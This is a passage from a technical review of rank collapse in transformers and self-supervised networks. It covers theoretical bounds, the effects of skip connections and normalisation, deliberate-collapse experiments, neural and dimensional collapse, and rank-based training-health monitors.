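where d_qk is the dimension of the queries and keys, and β is an upper limit on the size of the weights in any head. Size here means the square root of a matrix's largest absolute row sum times its largest absolute column sum.

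For a single layer, the bound is r₁ ≤ c r₀³, so each layer cubes the residual, up to a constant factor. If √c · r₀ is 0.5, then √c · r is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. The decay is "doubly exponential" because the exponent 3ᴸ grows exponentially. If √c · r₀ is 1 or more, the bound doesn't guarantee decay, although Dong and colleagues saw collapse well outside the range it covers.

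In the first example, the gap shrank by a factor of four each time because the weights were fixed. Real attention weights depend on the tokens, and this dependence causes the cubic shrinkage. Suppose the tokens are −1, 0 and 1, and the score between two tokens is their product. The token with value 1 gives weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 to the three tokens and becomes 0.575. In the next round, the weights are more even (0.23, 0.32 and 0.45) and it becomes 0.125. After a third round, it is 0.0013.

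As the tokens become more alike, so do their scores, so they attend in nearly the same way and receive nearly the same average. Softmax ignores any constant added to all of a token's scores, so two tokens can attend differently only through the term that contains the residual twice, once from the query and once from the key. Multiplying by the remaining spread in the values adds the third factor.

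The theorem applies to trained as well as random weights, but it covers only networks made entirely of attention layers. Its proof also requires every token to attend to every other token, which doesn't happen in GPT-style models.

### Skip connections and feed-forward blocks

A skip connection adds the average to the old value, so 0, 4 and 8 in the first example would become 3, 8 and 13. The gap between the smallest and largest values grows from 8 to 10, but the mean doubles from 4 to 8, so the tokens are still more alike relative to their size. Skip connections therefore preserve differences, but tokens can still become more similar after normalisation.

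Dong and colleagues explain the benefit by splitting the network into paths. Each path goes through one head per layer, and the output is the sum over all paths. Skip connections add paths that bypass some layers. With L layers, the number of paths that pass through exactly l heads is

$$\binom{L}{l}H^{l}$$

including one path that bypasses every layer and delivers the input unchanged. Dong and colleagues use this to prove that infinitely many choices of weights keep the residual from shrinking at any depth. The simplest choice sets all the value weights to zero, so that attention does nothing. The proof therefore shows that collapse is avoidable with skip connections, but not that every network with them avoids it.

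They also trained small six-layer attention networks with skip connections to memorise labels, sort letters and find the outer points of a set, then tested paths of different lengths separately. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 80%, 60% and 65% on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. The trained networks seem to have relied mostly on short paths.

Feed-forward blocks have a less certain effect. If a block stretches the difference between any two inputs by a factor of at most λ, λ multiplies c in the bound. A larger λ allows slower collapse but doesn't guarantee it, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the residual.

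### Masks and LayerNorm

GPT-style models use a causal mask, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. With equal attention weights, token values of 0, 4 and 8 become 0, 2 and 4 after one round of averaging, and 0, 1 and 2 after a second. The later tokens move towards the first one.

Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, proved that collapse occurs under any mask that lets one token reach all the others, directly or through intermediate tokens. Their bound on the residual after t layers is

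$$r_t \le C\,(1-\epsilon^{\rho})^{t/\rho}$$

where C is a constant, ε is the smallest attention weight on any permitted connection, and ρ is the number of steps needed to reach the farthest token. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the bound falls by 10% per layer. With ρ = 4, as might happen when tokens attend only to a short window of recent text, it falls by only 0.0025%. This suggests that local attention slows collapse. These are guaranteed minimum rates, and the actual collapse can be much faster.

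Dong and colleagues argued that LayerNorm plays no role in rank collapse, because folding its rescaling into the weight matrices gives a network of the same form. Wu and colleagues studied RMSNorm, a version of LayerNorm, and showed that this claim is wrong in general. If the value matrices only rotate or reflect the tokens, the tokens still collapse exponentially for suitable starting tokens. With other value matrices, they can settle at any rank from one to full.

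A small example shows how this is possible. Two tokens, (1, 1) and (1, −1), each attend to themselves with weight 3/4 and to the other with weight 1/4. Their averages are (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). A value matrix that doubles the second channel turns these back into (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the rank is still two after any number of layers. Without LayerNorm, Wu and colleagues had to assume that the product of the value matrices stays bounded as layers are added, which rules out doubling a channel at every layer. LayerNorm removes the need for this assumption because it resets the length of each token. The result shows that attention with LayerNorm can keep tokens apart, but not that training will produce weights that do so.

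### Collapse over context length

Tokens can also become alike because the text is long. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this "rank collapse in width", where width means the number of tokens T. Their analysis covers untrained layers, whose attention weights vary randomly around 1/T.

Suppose a text has T tokens, whose vectors start at right angles and have length 1. Each attention output is the sum of a shared part, which is the average of all the vectors, and an individual part, which depends on how that output's attention weights differ from 1/T. If the standard deviation of the weights equals their mean, both parts have a squared length of about 1/T, so any two outputs have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 after one layer. A second layer leaves the shared part unchanged but averages out most of the individual parts, whose squared length falls to about 1/T².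 In a text of 1,000 tokens, this raises the cosine similarity to about 0.999. Collapse over depth is therefore also faster in longer texts.

The same effect appears in the singular values of the attention matrix. As T grows, the largest approaches 1 and the second shrinks like 1/√T, leaving a "spectral gap" between them. Nait Saada and colleagues prove that the stable rank of XXᵀ, where X is the layer's output, approaches 1 even after one layer. This is partly a result of how they measure it. The singular values of XXᵀ are the squares of those of X, which exaggerates the largest one. The stable rank of X itself would stay near 2 in the example, although that is still tiny compared with 1,000. (The paper's rate of convergence, T⁻³, also seems too fast, since its own singular values imply 1/T.)

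Their remedy is to subtract 1/T from every attention weight, which removes the shared average. The stable rank then grows in proportion to T. In their experiments with untrained networks, this subtraction stopped collapse over context length, while LayerNorm and skip connections did not. It only slowed collapse over depth. That collapse occurred even when each token attended only to itself, because multiplying many random value matrices also amplifies a few directions more than the others.

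The analysis doesn't cover training, which can make attention far from uniform. Nait Saada and colleagues suggest the analysis may explain the success of the Differential Transformer, which subtracts one set of softmax weights from another. But subtraction may not be the best approach in trained models. In *Integral Transformer*, Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025) instead averaged several sets of scores before the softmax. They report less collapse in the upper layers than with differential attention, and their 1.2-billion-parameter model had a higher average accuracy on eight benchmarks (48.9% against 47.6%).

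### Why collapsed networks stop learning

If three tokens all equal 4, every weighted average of them is 4. Changing the queries and keys changes the attention weights but not the output, so the queries and keys receive no gradient. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) derives this effect for networks at initialisation and finds that it is worse in very deep ones. This is a serious problem because the network would have to change its queries and keys to attend more selectively and stop the averaging.

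The gradients of the value weights can vanish or explode, depending on the scale of the initial weights. In the model of Nait Saada and colleagues, the squared size of these gradients grows at least as fast as T^(L−1) in a network of L layers. In their experiments, LayerNorm prevented this growth but not the rank collapse.

### Post-Norm transformers

Unlike the Pre-Norm models described earlier, the original transformer normalises the hidden state after adding each block's output (Post-Norm). Deep Post-Norm models are hard to train. In *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) trace this difficulty to rank collapse from which the models fail to recover.

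They measure token similarity t, the share of a matrix's total squared length that remains after replacing every token with the average token. It is 1 when all tokens are identical. At initialisation, causal attention is close to an equal average over each token and its predecessors. For long texts, and ignoring the feed-forward blocks, their formula for the similarity t′ after an attention block simplifies to

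$$\frac{t'}{1-t'} \approx (1+s)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

where s measures the strength of attention's contribution relative to the hidden state. In a Post-Norm network with their standard initial weights, s is 1/9 in every layer. A similarity of 0.1 would therefore rise to about 0.95 over 48 layers. The feed-forward blocks counteract this only slightly, lowering similarity by at most about 0.011 per layer. In a Pre-Norm network, the residual stream grows with depth, so s falls and similarity rises more slowly.

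When Wang and colleagues subtracted the uniform average from the attention weights at initialisation, the growth in similarity largely disappeared. This supports their explanation that averaging causes the growth.

Training could reduce high initial similarity between tokens. However, once tokens are nearly identical, weight updates increase the norm of the hidden states entering RMSNorm, which shrinks the gradients passing back through it. If each normalisation multiplied the gradient by 0.9, the 96 normalisations in a 48-layer model would reduce it to 0.004% of its original size. The early layers would then receive almost no signal to separate the tokens.

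A collapsed network produces the same prediction at every position, so its loss is lowest when it predicts each token in proportion to how often it occurs in the training data. In the collapsed 48-layer runs of Wang and colleagues, the loss stayed near the value this prediction gives. *KiteNorm* (2026) proposes a way to stabilise Post-Norm models. It also studies the link between token alignment and vanishing gradients, and measures alignment on trained weights.

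### What happens in ordinary trained models

Dong and colleagues tested their theory on trained BERT, ALBERT and XLNet models, using 32 extracts of 128 tokens from biographies. The residual fell rapidly towards zero when they removed the skip connections, but not when they left them in place. However, removing the connections from a trained model gives every later block inputs unlike those it was trained on. Dong and colleagues raise this problem to explain why the feed-forward blocks seemed not to help, and they expect that retraining would slow the collapse. The experiment therefore shows what attention does in a network whose skip connections have been removed after training, but gives little evidence about ordinary networks.

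Training without skip connections from the start is a fairer test. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (Masumura and Taki, 2025) did this with small image classifiers. It also tested a modified attention that carries part of each layer's attention scores into the next. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, where guessing would score 1%.

| Layers | Ordinary attention | Modified attention |
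|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 40.1% |
| 2 | 40.1% | 56.9% |
| 4 | 32.3% | 64.4% |
| 8 | 17.2% | 49.9% |
| 12 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

With ordinary attention, using more than two layers hurt performance. Rank collapse is a plausible cause, but skip connections also help gradients pass through deep networks that have no attention, so the table isn't enough to distinguish rank collapse from poor gradient flow.

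Masumura and Taki also examined models with skip connections. In GPT-2 Medium and an image classifier, the most common cosine similarity between tokens was close to 1, which they call "partial rank collapse". This is weak evidence of collapse because a single outlier channel can greatly raise cosine similarity in GPT-2. The modified attention removed the peak near 1 and lowered perplexity from 20.85 to 19.61, but something other than reduced collapse may explain the improvement.

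*Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (Yusupov, Maksimov et al., 2025) argues that attending strongly to the first token makes the other tokens converge on it. The derivation leaves out skip connections, which the paper acknowledges prevent complete collapse. It also ignores the small value vectors of attention sinks, because of which attending to a sink may instead reduce mixing. In LLaMA-3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen-2.5 7B, the paper found lower effective rank for film reviews rewritten to put the important words first or last. However, the rewritten reviews were also harder for the models to predict, and the paper measured rank without centring the hidden states.

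*ShiftRAG* (2026) reports that in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, tokens become more aligned in later layers while effective rank falls or stays low. Training the models for document retrieval as well as text generation made this worse. Later layers may well be less varied than earlier ones, but this doesn't mean they have collapsed completely. In the audit described earlier, for example, the last layer of Qwen3-0.6B was far from rank one.

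Low rank can also be temporary. According to *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), rank falls during training before a model learns a task, and it falls most in the deepest layers. In an eight-layer model, RankMe fell to 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last. The layers then reorganised as the model learned the task.

### Collapsing a network on purpose

The clearest evidence about collapse during training comes from Hofmann and Mäder's *Force without transmission* (2026). They trained Pre-Norm language models with 12 or 24 layers and about 9 or 11 million parameters. Each block multiplied the skip connection by a factor α. They kept α at its normal value of 1 for 1,500 steps, then lowered it gradually to 0.02 by step 3,000. They counted a network as collapsed when the stable rank of the last block, after centring, fell below 1.5, compared with nearly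 8 in healthy networks.

In the main study, two of ten networks dipped below the threshold but recovered before the collapse had settled. The other eight stayed collapsed for 4,000 more steps without treatment, as did all ten in a replication. The eight had losses between 7.55 and 7.63 nats, almost the same as the 7.64 that a model would get by predicting only from token frequencies. Attention was nearly uniform, at 94–99% of its maximum entropy, compared with 65–69% in healthy networks.

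Hofmann and Mäder then tried to repair the networks by adding a term to the loss. For centred tokens with stable rank R and d channels, they defined Q = √(R − 1), which is zero at complete collapse, and compared

$$\text{penalty} = 1-\frac{Q^2}{d-1}, \qquad \text{hinge} = \max(0,\,Q_{\text{healthy}}-Q)$$

The slope of the penalty with respect to Q is proportional to Q, so it shrinks as the network collapses. The hinge has a slope of −1 however severe the collapse is, and its gradient was about 9% of the main loss gradient, compared with 0.3% for the penalty. Neither term repaired any network, nor did a third term based on cosine similarity. Raising the hinge's strength tenfold and exempting it from gradient clipping, which limits the size of updates, did not help either.

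The gradients were not reaching the weights that had to change. In 17 of the 18 collapsed networks, the main loss gradient on the query and key weights was below 0.000001 in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. The hinge gradient was strong in the first block but nearly vanished by the last. It raised the rank to 8 or 9 in the first block, but the rank fell back to between 1.6 and 2.7 by the middle of the network.

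Restoring the skip connections worked much better. Gradually raising α back to 1 recovered the rank in all 18 networks. The table shows how many networks regained their rank when Hofmann and Mäder instead switched α directly to a fixed value.

| New value of α | Main study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.3 | 7 of 8 | 9 of 10 |
| 0.6 | 8 of 8 | not tested |

Every network had been healthy when α first fell to 0.1, so networks can be either healthy or collapsed at the same setting. Delay also made recovery harder. When 24-layer networks stayed collapsed for at least 500 more steps before the switch to 0.3, none recovered, compared with eight of ten without the delay.

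Restoring the rank did not fully restore performance. The recovered networks still had losses 0.21 to 0.56 nats higher than healthy networks at the same training step. The median gap of 0.44 nats means they gave the correct token about 36% less probability on average. Some of the gap may reflect training time lost during the collapse.

The two repairs weren't compared quite fairly, because the loss terms were tested with α still at 0.02, while restoring the skip connections removed the cause of the collapse. A better test would add the loss terms at α = 0.1, where a network can be healthy but a collapsed one often doesn't recover. Hofmann and Mäder don't claim that loss terms can never repair rank collapse.

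### When the risk is real

Very deep Post-Norm models are the clearest practical case of rank collapse, especially when trained with high learning rates or too little warm-up (the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually). Networks with missing or very weak skip connections are also at risk.

Pre-Norm models with normal skip connections seem much safer. In Hofmann and Mäder's experiments, networks collapsed only when α fell to 2–3% of its normal value. With α fixed at 1, none of 24 runs collapsed, even with extreme weight decay or initial weights up to 16 times larger. These models were small, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

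A sudden rise in the learning rate can collapse the rank even with skip connections intact. Hofmann and Mäder multiplied the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps in eight 24-layer networks, and the rank fell below 1.5 within ten steps. The query and key weights continued to receive gradients, and all eight networks recovered their rank without intervention after 1,110 to 3,540 steps. With a 32-fold increase, no network had recovered after 4,000 steps, though the rank was still rising. The eight that recovered still ended with losses 0.86 to 1.04 nats higher than copies trained without the increase. Returning to the checkpoint from before the increase would have lost only 200 steps of training.

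## When does a change in rank mean damage?

In Hofmann and Mäder's experiments, the networks that regained their rank still predicted text worse than networks that had never collapsed. An image classifier can also lose most of its directions while its accuracy improves, and a language model can gain directions while its predictions get much worse. Whether a change in rank is damage depends on what information the lost or gained directions carry and which tasks depend on it.

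### Dimensional collapse

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels. In one common approach, the network receives two copies of the same photograph, altered in different ways such as cropping and recolouring, and training pulls their output vectors (embeddings) together. A network that gives every image the same vector meets this goal perfectly but is useless, a failure called complete collapse. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR prevent it by also pushing apart the embeddings of different photographs.

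Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* that this push doesn't keep every direction in use. They trained SimCLR on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and computed the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional embeddings. Some of the matrix's singular values had dropped to zero. Different images still had different embeddings, but all the embeddings lay in a smaller subspace, which is called dimensional collapse.

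One cause is the alteration of the images. For a network with a single linear layer W, Jing and colleagues derived how the weights change during training:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W\,(\Sigma_{\text{data}} - \Sigma_{\text{alteration}})$$

The first matrix is a weighted covariance of the differences between photographs, and the second is a weighted covariance of the differences between two versions of the same photograph. Suppose photographs differ in colour with a variance of 1, while recolouring adds a variance of 4. If both variances stay fixed, the weights on colour shrink in proportion to e⁻³ᵗ, because 1 − 4 = −3. The network learns to ignore colour because it is a poor clue to whether two images come from the same photograph.

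The other cause needs at least two layers and can occur even when the alterations are mild. If two linear layers have matching singular values of size s in some direction, each grows at the rate xs³, where x is the strength of the training signal in that direction. If x stays at 1 in two directions whose values start at 0.5 and 0.1, the smaller value has only reached 0.102 by the time the larger reaches 5. In a single layer, where the rate is xs, both would grow by the same factor. The signal changes during real training, but in simulations by Jing and colleagues the smallest singular values also stayed far behind the others.

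SimCLR limits the harm from dimensional collapse with a projector, a small network that follows the main one during training and that users discard afterwards. When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR without a projector, the main network's output collapsed. With one, the collapse mostly affected the projector. However, *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) still reports dimensional collapse in SimCLR's embeddings.

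### Neural collapse

A classifier trained with labels can lose even more directions and work well. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image classifier on seven datasets, and continued long after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. They split the covariance of the last layer's activations into two parts:

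$$\Sigma_{\text{total}} = \Sigma_{\text{between classes}} + \Sigma_{\text{within classes}}$$

As training continued, the variation within classes shrank towards zero, so all training images of a class ended up close to that class's mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, became equally long and spread as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1). With three classes, for example, the means form an equilateral triangle, with angles of 120 degrees between them. The classifier also increasingly chose the class with the nearest mean.

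With C equally common classes and complete collapse, the activations vary equally in C − 1 directions and not at all in the rest. For ten classes, the participation ratio and the covariance effective rank are then both exactly 9, even in a layer with 512 units. The class of every training image can still be read perfectly from the activations, so a rank this low is not necessarily a sign of damage.

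As the collapse progressed, the networks became more accurate on new images and more resistant to adversarial changes (small alterations designed to fool a classifier). Papyan and colleagues attribute these benefits to the new geometry, but the timing is weak evidence that the geometry caused them. They also chose each network's learning rate by its test error at the end of training, which favours runs that improve late. They measured the geometry on training images, so new images may cluster less tightly.

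Neural collapse removes the differences within each class. If the last layer gives all cats the same vector, no calculation on that vector can recover the breed. That layer is then ideal for telling cats from dogs, but only earlier layers may still contain information about the breed.

### Testing what can still be decoded

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of black cats, white cats, black dogs and white dogs. A layer represents each image with two numbers, one for species and one for colour, each either 1 or −1. The table shows what a classifier could read from the layer if one or both numbers became constant.

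| What the layer keeps | Directions in use | Species accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species and colour | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Species only | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Colour only | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Neither | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The species-only layer has the same singular values as the colour-only layer, so no rank measure can distinguish them. The species-only layer could result from neural collapse in a classifier trained on species, which keeps all the information its task requires, or from dimensional collapse in a self-supervised network trained with strong recolouring. The missing colour information matters only if a later task requires it. This is a greater risk for the self-supervised network, because people usually train such networks before they know the later tasks.

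To find out what a layer has kept, researchers train a readout on its hidden states, often a linear probe. A poor result can have several causes. Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*, separate them for a readout q that predicts a target C from a representation Z of an input X:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(C \mid Z)] = H(C \mid X) + I(C; X \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid Z)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid Z)\big)$$

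H(C | X) is the uncertainty that remains given the full input. I(C; X | Z) is the information that the representation has lost. The last term is the readout's error, the gap between its predictions and the best possible ones. None of the three can be negative, so a low loss shows that the representation has kept the information. A high loss doesn't show that the information is gone, because it can come from any of the three terms. For example, if a network stores the results of two coin tosses in swapped positions, a readout that reads each result from its original position does no better than chance, while one that reads both positions makes no mistakes.

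High rank doesn't guarantee useful content either. Santoso and colleagues construct an extreme case in which each input contains a text and some random numbers, and the network outputs only the random numbers. The output has equal variance in all directions, so its rank is as high as possible, but it contains no information about the text.

They also found large mismatches between rank and content in trained networks that turned corrupted text into a series of vectors. They tested whether the vectors could be used to identify the clean original among 40,000 candidates. The effective rank of the vectors is shown before and after averaging them over each text.

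| What the network learned to predict | Rank, averaged vectors | Rank, separate vectors | Originals identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own vectors for the clean text | 15.8 | 15.8 | 6.3% |
| The characters of the clean text | 4.8 | 9.7 | 97.3% |
| The characters, with a term that spreads the vectors | 15.8 | 33.0 | 98.8% |

Santoso and colleagues emphasise that the networks in the first and last rows have nearly equal rank, though this is true only of the averaged vectors. The middle row is a clearer counterexample, because that network has a lower rank than the first by both measures and still identifies almost every text. A speech generator trained on the frozen vectors got 99.2% of words wrong with the first network and 21.5% with the last, so the failure wasn't specific to the matching test. Each row is a single training run, and the training methods differ in several ways besides the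 prediction target.

### Why a rise in rank can help one task and harm another

A change in rank can affect a readout even when no information is lost. Readouts often include a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting. A target that depends on a low-variance direction requires a large weight, so the penalty makes that target harder to read.

In one direction, let the representation be √λ·g and the target θ·g, where g is a standard normal variable and λ is the direction's variance. With a penalty of μ times the squared weight, the best weight is w = θ√λ/(λ + μ). It leaves a part θμ/(λ + μ) of the target's coefficient unexplained. Adding up the squared remainders over all directions gives the readout's error:

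$$R = \sum_i \theta_i^2\left(\frac{\mu}{\lambda_i+\mu}\right)^2$$

Santoso and colleagues give an example with two directions, a total variance of 2 and a penalty of μ = 1. The table adds the case of equal variances.

| Variances | Effective rank | Error if the target lies along direction 1 | Error if it lies along direction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 1.38 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 1.2 and 0.8 | 1.96 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
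| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Raising the effective rank from 1.38 to 1.96 more than halves the error for one target and increases it by 62% for the other. The representation contains the same information in every row because each version is a stretched copy of the others. All the errors approach zero as the penalty does.

Many targets depend on both directions. When the variances are 1.8 and 0.2, a small increase in rank helps unless direction 1 accounts for more than 93% of the sum of the target's squared coefficients. When they are 1.2 and 0.8, the threshold is 65%. In this model, spreading out a very uneven representation therefore helps nearly every target, but exceptions are common once the representation is fairly even. Equal variances also give the smallest worst-case error, which is a good reason to prefer high rank when the later tasks are unknown, but it doesn't mean that rank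 will predict performance on a particular task.

The penalty also matters when testing a collapsed classifier. Suppose the only remaining trace of a cat's breed has variance 0.01. A readout with a penalty of 1 leaves 98% of the breed signal's variance unexplained, while a penalty of 0.0001 leaves only 0.01%. Researchers should therefore try several penalties before concluding that a distinction has been lost.

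### Rank as a measure of health

The best evidence that rank predicts performance comes from self-supervised image models. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) tested 110 models from five training methods on 11 datasets. Within a method, models whose embeddings had a higher RankMe score usually gave more accurate linear readouts, even on datasets unlike the training images. When training settings were chosen by RankMe score, without labels, ImageNet accuracy was on average less than half a percentage point lower than when they were chosen with labels.

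They also gave warnings that later users of the measure have not always followed. They described high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and some of their models had full rank and poor accuracy. They advised comparing only runs of the same method. Their experiments deliberately varied settings that directly affect rank, which probably made the relationship between rank and performance stronger than it would be among models that differ in other ways.

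They argue from theory that a linear readout's output can't have a higher rank than its input, apart from one extra dimension for the bias. A low-rank embedding therefore can't closely reproduce the labels of many classes, although raising the rank above the number of classes doesn't help further. Low rank limits squared error more strictly than accuracy. For example, if the means of 100 tight classes lie around a circle, a linear classifier with two inputs can give the correct class the highest score every time.

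*A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) also supports the use of rank, citing work that found dimensional collapse to be a good proxy for later performance. Wang cites papers by Kumar and colleagues (2021), Lyle and colleagues (2023) and Dohare and colleagues (2024) in which falling rank accompanies a loss of the ability to keep learning, including in reinforcement learning. But effective rank was an inconsistent guide in the continual-learning tests by Robine and colleagues.

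Recent results from self-supervised models are also mixed. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) compared several ways of training a network to detect disease in brain scans and found that methods with higher effective rank were not always more accurate. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026) reports that less evenly spread representations helped models that plan by predicting future states.

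### Rank and performance in language models

The largest controlled test in language models is *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 108 small models with 4 to 75 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and systematically varied the training settings. They mainly studied the unembedding matrix, which turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Earlier papers had blamed low rank in this matrix for poor performance. They also measured the last token's hidden state in the final layer. The table shows the correlation between rank and loss. A negative number means that models with higher rank predicted text better.

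| Adjustment | Unembedding matrix | Final hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.70 | 0.77 |
| Model size and amount of training data | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| All training settings | −0.13 | −0.12 |

Without adjustment, the two correlations are strong but point in opposite directions. Model size is probably part of the reason, because it affects both a model's loss and the share of its dimensions that it uses. A different adjustment for size and data, based on a standard scaling law, left both correlations almost unchanged, so the result in the middle row depends on the adjustment method. The last row is the most informative. Neither correlation there is statistically significant, which shows that rank adds little for someone who already knows how a model was trained. This doesn't rule out a causal role for rank, because if a setting improves a model by raising its rank, adjusting for the setting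 hides that effect.

Experiments that varied one setting at a time explain much of the overall correlation. Larger batches raised the rank of the unembedding matrix, but the loss was lowest at intermediate batch sizes. Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, but the smallest models predicted best with weak decay. Keeping the learning rate higher at the end of training raised both the rank and the loss.

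It is also now less clear that low rank explains why some small models get worse late in training. In Pythia-14M, the loss rises near the end of training, just as the rank drops sharply. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model that differed only in how its attention blocks were arranged, and neither change occurred. Another version reached a much lower rank without any rise in loss. But that version trained on only 8 billion tokens, so it might have gotten worse later.

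Some of the smallest models performed well despite very low rank, but their loss rose sharply when Kulkarni and colleagues stored their weights at lower precision. A low-rank matrix can therefore be adequate for a model's ordinary use and still make the model fragile when precision is reduced.

In finished models, higher rank may even accompany worse performance. Among the eight language models that Chakraborty and colleagues examined, those with higher participation ratio or effective rank tended to score lower on three public benchmarks. None of these correlations was statistically significant, and model size may account for part of them.

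### When damage raises the rank

In all these comparisons, the models differ in many ways. Wang's October 2026 study instead damaged one model deliberately. Starting from Qwen3-0.6B, Wang continued training for 1,000 steps on a set of instructions and answers, in four different ways and with three random seeds for each:

- ordinary training, as the healthy reference
- a learning rate 15 times higher, with no warm-up
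- the same eight examples over and over
- only one type of question from the set

The measurements below come from held-out text and use the last layer, with normalised token vectors.

| Training | Held-out loss | Covariance effective rank | Centred RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.53 | 175 | 813 |
| High learning rate | 3.15 | 183 | lower than ordinary |
| Eight repeated examples | 4.43 | 329 | 878 |
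| One type of question | 2.59 | 179 | 816 |

The model trained on eight examples has a 75% higher loss than the healthy one, which raises perplexity from about 13 to about 84. It also has by far the highest rank on both measures, so selecting for high rank would pick the worst model in the table. Comparing ranks with the untouched model would also be misleading, because its effective rank was 192 and ordinary training lowered it.

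The repeated examples spread the variance over more directions. Total variance rose from 650 in the untouched model to 820, while the variance along the leading direction fell from 85 to 75. With normalised tokens, the mean cosine similarity is almost exactly 1 − (total variance / 1,024), where 1,024 is the number of channels, so it fell from about 0.37 to 0.20. The tokens became less alike as the predictions got worse, and Wang doesn't claim to know why.

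The high learning rate had the opposite effect on centred RankMe, which fell by 3.6 times the combined standard deviation of the seeds. The effective rank rose slightly, but within the variation between seeds. In a second set of runs, centred RankMe fell for all three seeds, while the original uncentred RankMe rose for two and fell for one. The two measures probably differed because the average token vector, which affects only the uncentred one, became shorter and so dominated the singular values less.

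The evidence that rank rises with damage comes from one kind of damage in one small model, though the rise appeared with all three seeds. Training on one type of question raised the loss by only 2%, which Wang considers too little to count as damage.

### Can rank give an early warning?

If damage can raise or lower rank, a monitor has to detect changes in both directions. Wang tested such a monitor by training three seeds normally for 300 steps, then splitting each run into four branches of 600 steps. One branch continued normally, one used the high learning rate, and one used the repeated examples. The fourth trained on school mathematics problems at eight times the normal learning rate.

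Every 10 steps, the monitor computed five measures, including centred RankMe, effective rank and mean cosine similarity. It expressed each as a number z of standard deviations from its healthy average and added up the evidence for a rise:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

The same sum computed with −z detects a fall. Small fluctuations cancel, but a measure that stays two standard deviations above average adds 1.5 at every check until the sum crosses a threshold and triggers an alarm. For each seed, Wang set the averages and thresholds using only the healthy branches of the other two seeds. The simpler competing warning triggered when the held-out loss rose three standard deviations above its healthy average.

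| Branch | First alarm from the monitor | Warning from the loss |
|---|---|---|
| High learning rate | 10–20 steps | 10 steps |
| Repeated examples | 20–30 steps | 20–30 steps |
| Mathematics | 20–60 steps | 10 steps |
| Normal training | 60, 460 and 450 steps (false alarms) | none |

The monitor detected damage in all nine damaged branches, but it did so earlier than the loss in only one, by a single check of 10 steps. A monitor that checked only for falling RankMe would have completely missed the damage from repeated examples. The direction of the change that triggered the alarm helped distinguish that failure from the other two.

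The false alarms in all three healthy branches are a more serious problem. Healthy seeds differ slightly from one another, and two seeds are too few to show how much. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% across ten tests (five measures in two directions) requires a rate of at most 0.5% per test. With two healthy runs, a researcher can observe only rates of 0%, 50% or 100%. Measuring each run's change from its own starting point removed only one of the three false alarms.

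The loss was hard to beat because the large sample of text made it very stable. It is also easy to measure for a language model, since the next token serves as the label. But Wang measured the loss and the rank on the same text, so the test doesn't show whether rank could serve as a warning of damage to abilities that this text doesn't test.

The mathematics branch also shows that damage depends on the task. Its loss on new mathematics problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10, while its loss on the original kind of instructions rose from 2.58 to 2.98. An alarm is correct for someone who needs the model to keep following general instructions, but it would interrupt successful training for someone who only wants a better mathematics model.

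## How do these artifacts mislead interpretability tools?

Wang's monitor used rank to check whether a model still predicts text well. Researchers use other tools to study what a model has learned. Attention maps show which parts of an input the model attends to, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) split hidden states into simpler parts that people can try to interpret. A few tokens with very large hidden states can distort both tools.

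### Bright spots on an empty background

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Most also have a separate class token, whose final hidden state summarises the image. A map of the class token's attention often outlines the main object. But in many models, the map also has bright spots in featureless areas such as plain sky.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) traced these spots to patches whose hidden states had unusually large norms. In the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, most patches had an output norm below 100, but 2.37% had one above 150. These high-norm patches closely resembled their neighbours, so they showed little that their neighbours didn't. They began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and only after about a third of training.

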